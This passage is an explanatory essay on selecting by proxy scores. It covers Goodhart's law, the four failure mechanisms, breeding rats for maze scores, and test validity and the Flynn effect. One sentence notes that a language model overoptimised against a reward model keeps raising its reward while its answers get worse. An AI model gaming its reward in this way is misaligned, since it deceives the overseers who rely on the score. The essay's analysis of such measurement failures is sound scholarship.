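# Selecting on a test score: how the score can come apart from the trait it was meant to track

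## What it means to select on a score

Selecting on a score means choosing among candidates by a measurement that stands in for a quality the chooser cannot observe directly. Animal breeders do this with performance tests, universities with entrance examinations, and some fertility patients with genetic predictions about their embryos. AI developers do it with automatic ratings of their models' answers. In each case the measurement only partly reflects the desired quality, and selection favours anything that raises the score, whether or not it is desired.

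Suppose a dog breeder wants calm dogs. Judging how calm a dog is would take years and many situations, but she has only an afternoon to test forty puppies. She leaves each one in a room with a stranger for 300 seconds and counts the seconds it spends not barking. She keeps the five quietest, breeds from them once they have grown up, and tests the new litters in the same way.

Calmness is the target trait, the property the breeder wants more of. The number of seconds a puppy stays quiet is the score, or proxy, the measurement she uses in place of the target trait. Some puppies stay quiet for other reasons. One is deaf, another is frozen with fear, and a third is half asleep after a meal. The discrepancy is the part of a score that does not come from the target trait. It may be inherited, like some forms of deafness, or accidental, like the effect of the meal. The difference matters as soon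 as she breeds the puppies she selected, because their offspring can inherit deafness but not the effect of a meal.

Selection intensity measures how hard she selects. If the forty puppies average 180 quiet seconds, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 40, and the five she keeps average 244, the gap is 64 seconds, or 1.6 standard deviations, so the selection intensity is 1.6. It would have been higher if she had kept only the quietest puppy. A round is one cycle of scoring, choosing and producing the next set of candidates.

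Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a given population, that is due to genetic differences. It depends on the population as well as the trait. In a kennel where the puppies' upbringing varied more, for example, the heritability of quietness would usually be lower. A polygenic score predicts a trait by adding up the estimated effects of many genetic variants, so it can be calculated for an embryo, which cannot take a test. A reward model is an AI model that developers train on human judgments to score another model's outputs. Developers use reward models because people cannot read and rate every answer produced during training.

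### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known statement of the problem with scores comes from monetary policy. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), a short paper on the ways metrics fail, quotes this wording. Goodhart's claim was about two quantities that move together while nobody is trying to control either, but stop moving together once a government pushes on one of them.

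Most people know Goodhart's law in a later form. In *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the audit of British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The open-research glossary FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law* links her sentence to examination performance. A year before Strathern's paper, Hoskin's *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* (1996) attached Goodhart's name to the rule that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Between 1975 and 1997, a remark about how statistical relations tend to behave became a categorical rule about measures in general. Neither version implies that the thing being measured gets worse.

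Campbell's law is that the more people rely on a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more they will corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The American psychologist Donald Campbell arguably made this point before Goodhart. If teachers drill pupils for an examination, the marks lose meaning, and the pupils may also miss the lessons that the drilling replaced. Campbell had in mind people who know about the indicator and have a stake in it, but scores can also mislead when the subjects know nothing about the test, as with puppies timed by a stopwatch.

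### Four ways a score and a trait come apart

Scott Garrabrant, an AI safety researcher, proposed that Goodhart's law covers at least four different mechanisms, which Manheim and Garrabrant later described more formally. In their simplest setting, a selector cares about a goal G, sees only a metric M, and accepts every candidate whose M reaches a threshold c.

The regressional mechanism requires only noise. Let M = G + X, where M is the score, G is the trait, and X is a random, bell-shaped error. A candidate with a very high M probably has both a high G and a high X. The five quietest puppies in a test tend to be calmer than average, but they also tend to have been sleepier than average that afternoon, so we would expect them to bark more on a second test, by an amount that a simple formula predicts. Selection still works in this model, because raising the threshold raises the expected calmness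 of the puppies that pass, though by less than it raises their scores.

Extremal failure happens when selection reaches scores outside the range where the score tracks the trait. Quieter puppies may well be calmer among those with 100 to 250 quiet seconds, but many of the puppies that never bark at all may be deaf or terrified. Manheim and Garrabrant separate two versions of this failure. In one, the selector learned too simple a rule from too few observations, and the terms she left out become important only far from the middle. In the other, the process itself changes beyond some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for. A breeder who tests forty puppies may never meet the problem, but one who tests forty thousand and keeps the top five very likely will.

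The causal mechanism starts when the selector intervenes on the candidates before choosing among them. If the breeder gives every puppy a heavy meal before the test, their quiet seconds go up but their calmness doesn't change. If some puppies eat more than others, she will be selecting partly for appetite. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, pupils' results on two tests at a school correlate partly because both depend on general test-taking skill. If a teacher trains that skill, the results will probably correlate less, which makes one less informative about the other even if the pupils are no worse off.

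In the adversarial case, someone else interferes with the score. The breeder buys puppies from a farmer who has heard about her test and tires them out on the morning of the sale. She then selects for the farmer's willingness to tire out dogs instead of the trait she wants. Campbell's law falls under this mechanism, the only one of the four that requires a second party with aims of its own. In practice the mechanisms mix, since some of the farmer's exhausted puppies will also be deaf and some will have scored well by luck.

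### Whether regression to the mean belongs on the list

The essay *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* disputes the regressional entry in Garrabrant's taxonomy. It considers a score that tracks a trait imperfectly but steadily, so that at every level the higher scorer is better on average, with none of the other mechanisms at work. After selection, the score is still the same decent, imperfect measure it was before, and it is no worse at the top of the range than elsewhere. Goodhart's wording requires a collapse, and Strathern's requires that the measure cease to be a good one, but neither happens in this case.

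As the essay acknowledges, a correlation calculated only among the selected few will usually be weaker than in the whole group, because their scores span a narrower range. So if a breeder finds that quiet seconds hardly predict calmness among her five quietest dogs, that does not show the test has become worse. The essay favors reserving Goodhart's name for failures beyond the error to be expected from an imperfect correlation.

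Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between goal and proxy to collapse, and the regressional case fits that definition poorly. Still, they point out that it affects every inexact measure, which makes it the most fundamental of the four types. The essay also acknowledges that people may be surprised by how much the top scorer and the best candidate can differ, even when score and trait correlate well.

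The objection looks right about the wording of the law, but the distinction also affects which puppies a breeder should choose. If regression is the only problem, the breeder should keep choosing the quietest puppies and expect less improvement than the stopwatch suggests, whereas under extremal failure the breeder should choose quiet puppies but not the very quietest. Every measurement contains error, so regression occurs everywhere. If both problems share a name, people will mistake the abundant evidence of regression for evidence of extremal failure, which is more severe.

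### How general the problem is

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) make the broadest claim in this literature. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, they argue that "proxy failure" is a risk in any system that pursues a goal. They describe a regulator that has a goal and rewards or selects agents according to a proxy. Neither the regulator nor the agents have to think, so the regulator can be a government or a population of peahens choosing mates.

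On this argument, regulators use proxies because they cannot observe most goals directly, cannot foresee every consequence of what they reward, and need to rank their options to choose consistently, which in practice means using a single number. Two conditions together push the proxy and the goal apart. First, the proxy must have consequences for the agents, through reward or selection. Second, the system must be complex enough that many causal routes lead to the proxy without passing through the goal. Any search among the routes, whether by scheming or by random mutation, will then sooner or later find the ones that raise the proxy most for the least effort, and those often contribute nothing to the goal.

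In 1902 French officials in Hanoi, afraid of plague, paid a bounty for each rat corpse and later one cent for each tail. Tailless rats soon appeared in the streets, and some residents bred rats for the money. A score can also mislead without any scheming. Some marsupials bear more young than they have teats, and one observer in 1920 watched 18 newborn Virginia opossums reach the pouch and compete for 13 teats. The race is in effect a test set by the mother, with speed as the measure of health. Newborn marsupials have exceptionally strong forearms, and John and colleagues reason that a weaker infant that put its growth into its forearms would beat a healthier one that had grown evenly.

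They do not claim that proxies always fail. A proxy that depends causally on the goal is hard to fake. Competition between regulators also helps. A firm whose bonus scheme rewards the wrong thing for long enough may go bankrupt, which ends the scheme. They acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested the idea that complexity makes divergence more likely, and that they do not know what a formal model of the common mechanism would look like. Their evidence is a long table of proxy failures from economics, education, ecology, neuroscience and machine learning. Because the cases were chosen as failures, the table shows the range of fields in which proxies fail but not how often they fail.

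The journal printed twenty commentaries with the article. In one, the evolutionary biologist Peter Nonacs argued that the opossums are not an example of failure. An infant racing for a teat will become a mother herself if she survives, so strong arms would be no advantage if they won her the race but killed her before she bred. Selection should therefore favor the best compromise between winning the race and surviving afterwards, which is also what the mother "wants". Nonacs made a similar point about peacocks. A peahen that picks a mate with a large tail has large-tailed sons, who give her more grandchildren, so the tail is an accurate guide to her real goal.

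*Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity* (Braganza, John and colleagues, 2024) is a reply to commentaries. John and colleagues took the range of those commentaries as confirmation that the scattered cases share one core. They conceded to Nonacs that one can always find some goal for which a given proxy has not failed. Failure exists only relative to a stated regulator, goal and agent. They still thought the race among newborn opossums was wasteful. Its outcome depends only on relative arm strength, so if all the newborns could agree to halve the size of their front paws, the same ones would win and all would save energy.

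The concession matters more than the dispute over opossums. In nature somebody has to assign the goal, and two biologists can assign different ones. A breeder can write down her goal before she starts. If she doesn't, and her dogs turn out quiet, she can decide afterward that quiet dogs were what she wanted.

The reply also distinguished "open" proxy failure, where the proxy was poor to begin with for reasons unrelated to anyone's pursuit of it, from "closed" proxy failure, where the pursuit itself makes the proxy worse. According to John and colleagues, the two can call for opposite responses, because relying more heavily on the proxy may help in the open case but will tend to make the closed one worse. In the dispute over regression to the mean, plain regression fits the open kind better, since the noise was in the test before the breeder began selecting on it.

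### Shortfall, stall and reversal

All these mechanisms concern the relation between score and trait, but a selector mostly wants to know what happened to the trait itself. The example of the pupils' test-taking skills shows that a trait can improve even as the score becomes a much less useful measure of it.

Suppose the breeder runs ten rounds and the average number of quiet seconds rises in every one. In a shortfall, calmness also rises, but by less, perhaps by one standard deviation while the score rises by two. In a stall, calmness rises for four rounds and then stops, while quiet seconds keep rising because the later gains come from deafness. In a reversal, calmness falls while the score rises, as it would if the quietest dogs in later litters were the ones that freeze in terror at a stranger.

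Within a single round, regression to the mean alone causes only a shortfall. Stalls and reversals have some further cause, such as a relation between score and trait that breaks down at the extremes, or a discrepancy that the litters inherit. A single programme can also go through all three in turn. When a language model is overoptimised against a reward model, for example, the quality of its answers first improves and later declines while the reward keeps rising. The breeder's record of quiet seconds looks the same in all three cases, so to tell them apart she needs a held-out measure, meaning another test of calmness that she didn't use to choose the dogs.

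## Rats bred for maze scores

From the 1920s to the 1940s, several American psychologists bred rats for their scores in mazes. Robert Tryon ran the best known of these programmes at the University of California, Berkeley, using the same maze and scoring method for years. Other researchers later gave his rats and their descendants tests he had not used for selection, so we can ask what else changed along with the score.

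### Tolman's unreliable maze

Tryon took over the project from his teacher Edward Tolman, whom Innis (1992) credits with the first published study of selective breeding for maze learning. Tolman wanted to find out which abilities made up maze learning and whether they varied independently. He reasoned that he could do this by finding out how many genes maze learning depended on and how those genes separated in breeding.

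Tolman (1924) ran 82 rats through an enclosed maze. He chose nine males and nine females to start a "bright" line, and the same number to start a "dull" line, based on a "rough pooling" of their errors, times and perfect runs. He selected from within batches, and some batches were brighter overall than others, so he did not always get the best or worst of the 82.

The bright parents had bright offspring and the dull parents had dull ones, but the gap shrank in the second generation, mainly because the bright line got worse. McClearn (1962), in *The Inheritance of Behavior*, reports that Tolman considered two explanations. One was inbreeding, which often weakens animals, as he had mated brothers with sisters. The other was that the maze was unreliable. Tryon (1930) called its reliability "a discouraging inadequacy". Reliability measures how closely a test's results agree when it is repeated,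 and the maze's was at best .509, where 1 is perfect agreement, so about half of the variation in scores was accidental. Some of Tolman's bright parents had probably scored well by luck, and their offspring could not inherit that luck. Tolman and Nyswander (1927), in *The Reliability and Validity of Maze-Measures for Rats*, concluded that the inheritance study needed a reliable maze first. It also needed a decision about which score to use, since wrong turns, time and perfect runs may rank the rats differently.

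### Tryon's seventeen blind alleys

Tolman, Tryon and their colleague Jeffress then built a largely automatic maze. A mechanical device delivered each rat into the maze without anyone touching the animal, and an electric recorder scored the run. The maze had 17 blind alleys, with food at the end. Each rat made 19 runs, and its score was the total number of times it entered a blind alley, so lower scores were better. Tryon plotted the scores on a scale from about 10 wrong entries to more than 200.

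Tryon reported in *Individual Differences* that this maze had a reliability of .99. Some of the rats learned it again six to eight months later, after more than a third of a rat's lifetime. Their old and new scores still correlated at about .8, so the maze measured some lasting property of the animal.

Tryon began selecting in 1927 with 142 rats, which according to Hamilton (1935) came from the mixed stocks of Berkeley's psychology and anatomy departments. He mated the brightest rats from the brightest litters with each other, and did the same with the dullest rats from the dullest litters. The litter matters because a pup's own score is partly luck, and its siblings' scores give more evidence of what it inherited. Hall's *The Genetics of Behavior* describes how Rundquist, who bred rats for running in a wheel, at first paired the most active ones regardless of what their parents were like.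 His active and inactive groups had not separated after four generations, and did so only once he bred within families.

After one generation, Tryon's two lines hardly differed. The gap then widened, and by the seventh generation the worst rats of the bright line scored about the same as the best of the dull line. Selection went on for at least eleven more generations, but Tryon called its effects after the seventh "negligible".

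Tryon attributed the separation to many genes with small effects. On this account, selection would gradually sort the helpful variants into one line and the unhelpful ones into the other, until each line was uniform and there was nothing left to select. But the lines never became uniform, and continued selection did not reduce the considerable variation within each. Hall found further evidence of this in crosses between the lines. If both lines had been uniform, the offspring would all have carried the same genes and scored much alike, but they varied as much as their own offspring did. Hall attributed this to the several sublines that Tryon kept within each line, which had probably ended up with different sets of genes.

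A line can also stop improving because the test has become too easy. W. T. Heron bred a second pair of lines at the University of Minnesota from different stock, using a different automatic maze. *The Inheritance of Maze Learning Ability in Rats* (Heron, 1935) covers the first four generations. In later generations, his maze no longer distinguished well among the bright rats. For the fifteenth, he lengthened the test to 32 runs, which let him choose better parents, and Heron (1941) reports that their offspring made markedly fewer errors. A test that was too easy may also have held back Tryon's bright line, though it would not explain why his dull line stopped changing as well.

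### Whether expectation produced the difference

In 1963 the psychologists Rosenthal and Fode gave students ordinary rats and told them, at random, that the animals were "maze-bright" or "maze-dull". The rats labelled bright appeared to learn better. Some readers took this to mean that experimenters' expectations might also have caused the difference between Tryon's lines.

Accounts disagree about the size of the effect. In Gizmodo's popular retelling, the students found clear differences, and the "bright" rats improved steadily while the "dull" ones levelled off. According to the online essay *Tryon's Rat Experiment*, the differences were small and only just statistically significant. They were significant only in one-tailed tests, which make significance easier to reach because they count only differences in the predicted direction.

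The essay's most important reply is that a student can influence a rat by handling it during a test, but nobody handled Tryon's rats during theirs. The timing also fits badly with the objection, because an experimenter who expects one line to do better expects it from the start, whereas Tryon's lines barely differed at first and took seven generations to diverge.

However, automation protects only the test. Hall warned that a mother can pass a trait to her young without genes, in the womb or in the nest, and advised breeders to check for this by giving newborns to foster mothers from another line. Tryon standardised the care of his animals, but dull mothers may still have raised their pups differently from bright ones. Still, Heron succeeded with other stock, and McClearn mentions a third success by Thompson, who in 1954 reported selecting on a graded series of maze problems instead of a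 single pattern. The main result, that differences in maze scores were partly inherited and that selection could greatly widen them, is therefore unlikely to have been an accident at Berkeley.

### What the bright rats were good at

Tryon advised psychologists to define a behaviour as a score in a particular maze under particular conditions, because a phrase like "maze ability" suggests a capacity to learn mazes of every kind.

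Results from unselected rats supported Tryon's caution. He ran 141 of them through his own maze and then through a similar one with 20 blind alleys, and the two error scores correlated at .77. Other laboratories, comparing mazes that were less alike, often got correlations nearer .6. The relation disappeared between mazes and other kinds of learning. At Stanford, a rat's maze errors did not predict how fast it would escape from a box by stepping on three pedals, or how well it would learn to tell a lit path from a dark one, although each of these tests was reliable. Tryon concluded that "there is no such fact as general learning ability" in rats, only a number of separate abilities.

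He did have a theory about the ability his own maze required. After 76 rats had learned the maze, he turned off the lights, covered it with a blanket, swapped sections around and cut out part of the path. The rats were upset at first, but within three runs they had returned to nearly the same rank order. He argued that sights, sounds and a memorised chain of movements could not explain this, so the better rats must have formed a general sense of the path's direction and distance.

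An experiment on the seventh generation of his lines fits this account. Krechevsky (1933) put the rats in a box where the correct route changed at random, so that the problem had no solution, and recorded which rule each rat seemed to be trying. The bright rats mostly went by position, for example by always turning left, while the dull rats mostly went by light and dark. Unselected colony rats tried both kinds of rule about equally often. If the founding rats already differed in what they attended to, a maze that had to be solved by its layout would have favoured those that attended to place. Tryon found the result intriguing but wanted someone to test rats of middling ability too.

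The bright rats were not better at every kind of learning. McClearn summarises a battery of tests that Searle gave both lines in 1949. The bright rats learned better when hungry and working for food, but the dull rats learned better when escaping from water. The bright rats moved about more in the maze but ran less in activity wheels. They were more emotional in open spaces, whereas the dull rats reacted more to some of the maze's mechanical features. Tryon had also noticed that his dull rats were more disturbed inside the maze than outside it. Some of their wrong turns may therefore have come from fright, just as some of the quietest puppies were frozen with fear.

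Searle's results also suggest that the bright rats may have scored better simply because they wanted the food more. Evidence from unselected rats counts somewhat against this. Tryon fed all his rats the same amount although they differed considerably in weight, and weight did not correlate with errors. In an experiment by Tolman and Honzik, rats made eleven runs with no food at the end of the maze and then eleven more with food, and their errors in the two halves still correlated at .67.

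Tryon wrote that Heron's separately bred lines differed somewhat in a second maze but apparently in nothing else that anyone had studied, including activity, hunger, reflexes and brain weight. McClearn adds that Heron's bright rats ran the maze faster and pressed a lever at a higher rate in a Skinner box, a chamber for studying learning by reward. Heron's dull rats never learned which of two alleys was correct. They learned only to stop going back into the same wrong one, so they chose correctly about half the time.

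The clearest result in favour of Tryon's dull line came twenty years after Searle's. Markowitz and Sorrells (1969, *Performance of "maze-bright" and "maze-dull" rats on an automated visual discrimination task*) tested 25 descendants of Tryon's lines in an apparatus with two compartments at each end, one lit and one dark. A door opened, a buzzer sounded five seconds later, and after another five seconds a shock ran through the floor everywhere except in the correct compartment. At first the lit compartment was correct, wherever it was. Each time a rat chose correctly ten times in a row, the correct compartment switched between lit and dark, for four problems in all. The descendants of the bright line made 51 errors on average and those of the dull line 37. When the rats only had to learn "go right" and then "go left", the lines did equally well.

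Shock might have explained the dull rats' advantage, since Searle had found that they learned better when they had something to escape. Markowitz and Becker (1969), in *Superiority of "maze-dull" animals on visual tasks in an automated maze*, therefore repeated the visual problems with hungry rats and a food reward. The dull line's advantage was larger this time, and the two lines no longer overlapped on any measure. So the kind of problem seems to have mattered more here than the kind of reward, which agrees with what Krechevsky had seen in the seventh generation. The tie on the left-right problems is weaker evidence, because all the rats solved them so quickly that a real difference might not have shown.

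Markowitz and Sorrells acknowledged that their finding disagreed with most earlier work on the same lines, so these results do not show that the dull rats were cleverer overall. In 1961 Fehmi and McGaugh had found the bright descendants better at telling horizontal from vertical stripes, also a visual problem, when the trials were closely spaced. A year later McGaugh and Thomson found no difference on a visual problem with closely spaced trials. The bright line apparently lost its advantage when trials were spread over long periods, which is puzzling because Tryon ran his rats through the maze once a day. A group at Berkeley also found the bright descendants more flexible and less stereotyped on several learning tasks.

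The outcome of such comparisons can also depend on how the rats grew up. Cooper and Zubek (1958), in *Effects of enriched and restricted early environments on the learning ability*, raised bright and dull rats in ordinary cages, in cages full of objects to explore, or in restricted surroundings. The two lines differed only when raised in ordinary cages, because enrichment brought the dull rats up to the bright rats' level without improving the bright ones, and restriction brought the bright rats down to the dull rats' level without making the dull ones worse. This evidence concerns bred lines of rats in general more than Tryon's in particular, and the bright rats may have failed to improve only because the test left them little room to do so. But Tryon held his rearing conditions constant for years, so his result, too, was shown only under those conditions.

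### Selection or chance

Breeding for wrong turns may not have made the dull rats better with lights, because any two small breeding lines will come to differ by chance. Each parent passes on only one of its two copies of a gene to each offspring, and when a few animals produce a whole generation, some variants spread and others vanish for reasons unrelated to the maze. Geneticists call this drift. If the bright line happened to lose variants that help a rat learn about light and dark, its descendants would tend to be poor at it.

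Markowitz and Becker had tested about a hundred rats by the end of 1969, and the lines they tested almost certainly differed. But all the rats came from one bright line and one dull line, so they provide only one comparison as evidence of what selection does, and testing more rats from those lines would not add another. Breeding several bright and dull lines in parallel would have shown which differences appeared every time. Keeping an unselected line alongside them would have shown which line had changed, which a comparison of bright with dull cannot do. Hall's sublines reduce the problem a little, but they all came from the same founders.

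The rats in the later tests were also many generations removed from Tryon's. According to McClearn, breeders at Berkeley had maintained the two lines without selection since the twenty-first generation, so both could keep changing by chance. By 1969 the lines may have differed in ways they had not in the 1930s. This is less of a concern for Krechevsky's experiment, which used rats from a line still under selection and compared them with unselected rats.

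Researchers can cross two lines to test whether the differences between them are inherited together. Krech, Rosenzweig and Bennett did so at Berkeley with cholinesterase, an enzyme that breaks down acetylcholine, one of the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells. The descendants of Tryon's bright rats had more of this enzyme activity in the cortex than those of his dull rats, and the team suspected that it reflected more efficient signalling and so better learning. They crossed the two lines and then mated the offspring with each other. This reshuffles the lines' genes in the second generation, so two traits should stay together only if they share genes or if their genes lie close together on a chromosome. Second-generation rats with more enzyme activity tended to make more errors, the opposite of what the team's theory predicted. The team also bred new lines for enzyme activity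 alone, and those with high activity were on the whole the poorer learners.

Markowitz's two studies compared only the lines themselves and did not test the 1969 visual problems with such a cross. It therefore remains unknown whether selection for a poor maze score improves a rat's learning about light or its escape from water.

Genetic drift is a much weaker defence of the idea that Tryon had bred generally cleverer rats. His two lines differed so much in the maze that their scores barely overlapped. If wrong turns had measured a general ability to learn, a similar gap should have appeared on most other learning tasks, and drift would have had to be very strong to reverse it on several of them. A simpler explanation is that those tasks depended on other genes, as the zero correlations in unselected rats had already suggested.

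## Before selecting: finding out what the score measures

Tryon's rats ranked almost identically every time he tested them in his maze, but breeding on their scores did not produce rats that learned better in general. A breeder can look for this kind of mismatch between score and trait before selecting, by working out why the animals' scores differ.

### Trait, test and luck

A puppy's score, the number of seconds it stays quiet, depends on its calmness, on other lasting features such as deafness, and on luck, such as whether it has just eaten. Suppose these account for 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the variation in scores.

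If the breeder tests all the puppies again a week later, the two sets of scores will correlate at .80, which is the test's reliability, because calmness and deafness are still there and only the luck has changed. The test's validity, meaning how well it measures what she wants to measure, is lower. The scores correlate with calmness at .71, the square root of .50.

Averaging several sittings of the same test cancels out the effect of luck but not the effect of deafness. To cancel out both, she needs to average different tests of calmness, each distorted by different things. The table compares the two approaches, assuming that all the tests are equally good and their distortions are unrelated.

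| What the breeder averages | Target trait | Specific to the test | Random error | Reliability | Correlation with the trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test, once | 50% | 30% | 20% | .80 | .71 |
| The same test four times | 59% | 35% | 6% | .94 | .77 |
| Four different tests, once each | 80% | 12% | 8% | .92 | .89 |

The repeated test is the most reliable of the three options, but four different tests track calmness much better. No matter how many times a single test was repeated, its correlation with calmness would never exceed .79.

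In practice the breeder doesn't know the shares, but she can estimate them from two correlations. The test's correlation with itself, .80, reflects both the trait and the test-specific part. Its correlation with a different, equally good test of calmness reflects the trait alone, and would be .50 here. The difference, .30, is the test-specific share. Tryon's maze correlated at .99 with itself and at .77 with a similar maze, so about 22 per cent of the variation in his scores was specific to his maze. The method fails if the two tests share a distortion. If both involve a stranger, for example, the breeder will count fear of strangers as part of the trait.

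There is plenty of evidence of the first kind for human mental tests. *Stability of Cognitive Abilities* (Breit et al., 2024) gathered 1,288 test–retest correlations from 205 studies of 87,408 people. Even high correlations cannot show how much of the stability in scores comes from the trait and how much from lasting peculiarities of the test.

Offspring can inherit such peculiarities, as they can inherit deafness, even when the causes seem purely cultural. Vocabulary scores depend on the words people have heard and read, but people may also differ genetically in how easily they learn words. Kan, Wicherts and colleagues (2013) concluded in *On the Nature and Nurture of Intelligence and Specific Cognitive Abilities* that the more heritable abilities also depended more on culture.

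The test-specific part can also be the largest. In the Morris water maze, a standard test of spatial memory, a mouse swims in a pool until it finds a platform hidden under the surface. *The causes of variation in learning and behavior* (Sauce and Matzel, 2013) describes an analysis that traced most of the differences between mice to three factors. Hugging the wall accounted for 49 per cent of the variation, floating passively for 19 and memory for 13. Breeding mice for short routes to the platform would therefore mostly select for leaving the wall. Because the score mixed these factors, researchers had wrongly concluded from one experiment that a mutation had no effect on spatial memory. Once the analysis separated the factors, it showed that the mutants' memory was impaired.

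### The general factor and a test's loading on it

The test-specific part is harder to find with intelligence, because nobody has a pure measure to compare the others with. Psychologists instead give the same people a battery of tests. People who do well on one usually do well on the rest, and the general factor, or *g*, is the common component that makes the scores correlate. A test's loading on *g* is its correlation with that component.

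In the simplest model, two tests correlate only because both depend on *g*, so their correlation equals the product of their loadings. Suppose vocabulary correlates with pattern puzzles at .56 and with recalling digits at .48, while the puzzles and the digits correlate at .42. Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third gives .64, the square of vocabulary's loading, so the loading is .8. The same steps give .7 for the puzzles and .6 for the digits. With a larger battery no set of loadings fits every correlation exactly, so a computer looks for the set that comes closest.

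Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variation that *g* accounts for, here 64 per cent for vocabulary. If the vocabulary test has a reliability of .90, another 10 per cent is error, and the remaining 26 per cent is stable but unrelated to *g*. Whether that 26 per cent is a problem depends on the target. For someone selecting for *g*, it makes the score differ from the trait, but much of it is what an employer of proofreaders wants. Geneticists face the same question when they use years of schooling, or the short reasoning test in the health database UK Biobank, as a stand-in for intelligence.

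A general factor summarises correlations but does not show what causes them. Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, point out that other theories are equally plausible. One is mutualism, in which separate abilities help each other develop and so become correlated without a single ability behind them.

### Whether mice have a general factor

Breeders can select animals for general learning ability only if such an ability exists. Tryon found no sign of it in rats, but later work on mice has found a modest general factor. Sauce and Matzel describe a battery of five tasks that Matzel's laboratory gave to 56 genetically varied mice: learning to fear a signal, learning to avoid a place, finding their way by keeping track of their own movements, telling odours apart and navigating by landmarks. Mice that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single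 factor accounted for 38 per cent of the variation.

Thirty-eight per cent is a modest share, because the largest component of five completely unrelated tasks would still account for at least 20 per cent. If all the tasks were equally related, 38 per cent would imply correlations of only about .2 between them. Correlations that small are easy to miss when comparing two tasks at a time, which may be partly why Tryon saw none.

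The factor seems to extend beyond learning. The researchers also put mice in a branching maze they already knew and measured how efficiently they searched it for food. Efficiency correlated at .60 with the mice's general learning score. An efficient search also requires remembering which places are empty, so Sauce and Matzel report a second task that made little demand on short-term memory. The mice learned that each of several objects signalled food under a particular partner object. They then saw an unfamiliar object and had to infer that the food was under the only other unfamiliar one. Success correlated at .44 with general learning.

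Fearful mice might do badly on every task, which would make fear look like a general factor. In *Dopamine D1 receptor density in the mPFC responds to cognitive demands*, a study of 98 mice, the experimenters took two precautions that make this less likely. They held each animal for 90 seconds a day, five days a week, for two weeks before testing, to even out stress. They also chose tasks that drew on different motives, so that hunger alone could not produce a high score on all of them.

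The evidence is weaker outside the laboratory. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* (2023) found that performance on one task was a poor predictor of performance on the others. The first component accounted for 20.4 per cent of the variation, and some tasks did not contribute to it positively. The overview in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons* (2024) gives a figure of 38 to 43 per cent for several experiments on laboratory mice and reports similar results for most birds, though not for song sparrows.

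There is probably a general factor that a breeder of laboratory mice could select for, but she would need a battery of tasks to measure it. If she selected on one task, she would mostly be selecting for something else. She would also need to know how heritable the general factor is, which she can't learn from correlations between tasks.

### Measurement invariance and the Flynn effect

When a population changes, the same score may stop meaning the same thing. A test has measurement invariance across two groups if people with the same level of the trait get the same score on average, whichever group they belong to. To check this, researchers fit one model to both groups:

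score on a test = starting level + loading × *g* + remainder

They then ask whether the loadings and starting levels can be equal in the two groups. Suppose *g* rises by half a standard deviation between two generations. A test with a loading of .8 should rise by .40 standard deviations, and one with a loading of .5 by .25. If the second test rises by .60, its starting level has moved, and something other than *g* has also raised the scores.

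The best-known application is to the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores across generations that James Flynn first documented. Pietschnig and Voracek (2015), in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, combined 271 samples totalling almost four million people from 31 countries. Full-scale scores rose by 0.28 points a year. Scores on fluid tests, which require reasoning about unfamiliar problems, rose by 0.41, and scores on crystallised tests, which draw on acquired knowledge, rose by 0.21. The gains have slowed in recent decades. Genetic change is far too small to explain them, so they are not a result of selection, but a breeder whose litters' scores go up faces the same question of whether the trait has risen or only the score.

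*Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues, 2004) examined five sets of scores. Three were new Dutch data: an adult intelligence test from 1967 and 1999, an aptitude test from 1984 and 1995, and a children's test from 1982 and 1993. The other two came from earlier studies. Measurement invariance failed because some subtests, though not all, had become easier or harder for people of the same underlying ability. Gains in the abilities the tests were designed to measure may therefore explain part of the rise in total scores, but not all of it.

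Other researchers ask whether the gains were largest on the tests that load most on *g*. *Is the Flynn effect on g?* (te Nijenhuis & van der Flier, 2013) pooled 11 comparisons of gains with *g* loadings, covering 16,663 people, and found a correlation of −.38 after corrections, so gains tended to be larger on tests with lower loadings. Guessing may hide part of this pattern. Te Nijenhuis et al. (2014) mention a reanalysis of one of these data sets in which correcting for increased guessing on the harder questions strengthened the negative correlation to −.82.

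A negative correlation between tests' *g* loadings and their score gains does not prove that *g* did not change. Suppose *g* rises enough to add .24 standard deviations to scores on a test with a loading of .8 and .15 to scores on a test with a loading of .5. Better schooling in puzzles then adds another .20 to the second test only. The less *g*-loaded test gains more, .35 against .24, so the correlation is negative even though *g* rose.

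Giangrande and colleagues argue that the gains are real. They used scores from 1,187 twins in Louisville, Kentucky, who were tested repeatedly between the ages of 7 and 15, from 1957 to 1999. Full-scale IQ rose by about three points a decade, and an estimated general factor rose by 3.10. But eight of the eleven subtests rose either more or less than their loadings on that factor predicted. Vocabulary fell short of the prediction by about 3.25 points a decade.

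The estimate for the general factor is not strong evidence that *g* itself rose. It comes from a model that assumes every subtest gains in proportion to its loading, but the gains on the eight subtests did not follow that pattern, and the model fitted the data poorly on most measures. Giangrande and colleagues argue more convincingly that a gain can matter even if it is not in *g*. Iodine deficiency and brain injury do not lower test scores in proportion to *g* loadings either, and nobody calls that damage "hollow".

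*Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* found that scores in Austria rose between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations between tests weakened, perhaps because people had become more specialised. Weaker correlations make a total score a poorer guide to *g*, but they do not show that average *g* fell. A real change can still meet the standard of measurement invariance. Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues (2024) reported a measurement-invariant decline in German school students' reasoning between 2012 and 2022.

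The most likely explanation of the Flynn effect is that people got better at many of the skills the tests measure, but unevenly, so the rise in IQ is a poor estimate of any rise in *g*. With a similar rise in scores, a selector who wants *g* would at best gain less of it than the scores suggest.

### Gains from taking the test again

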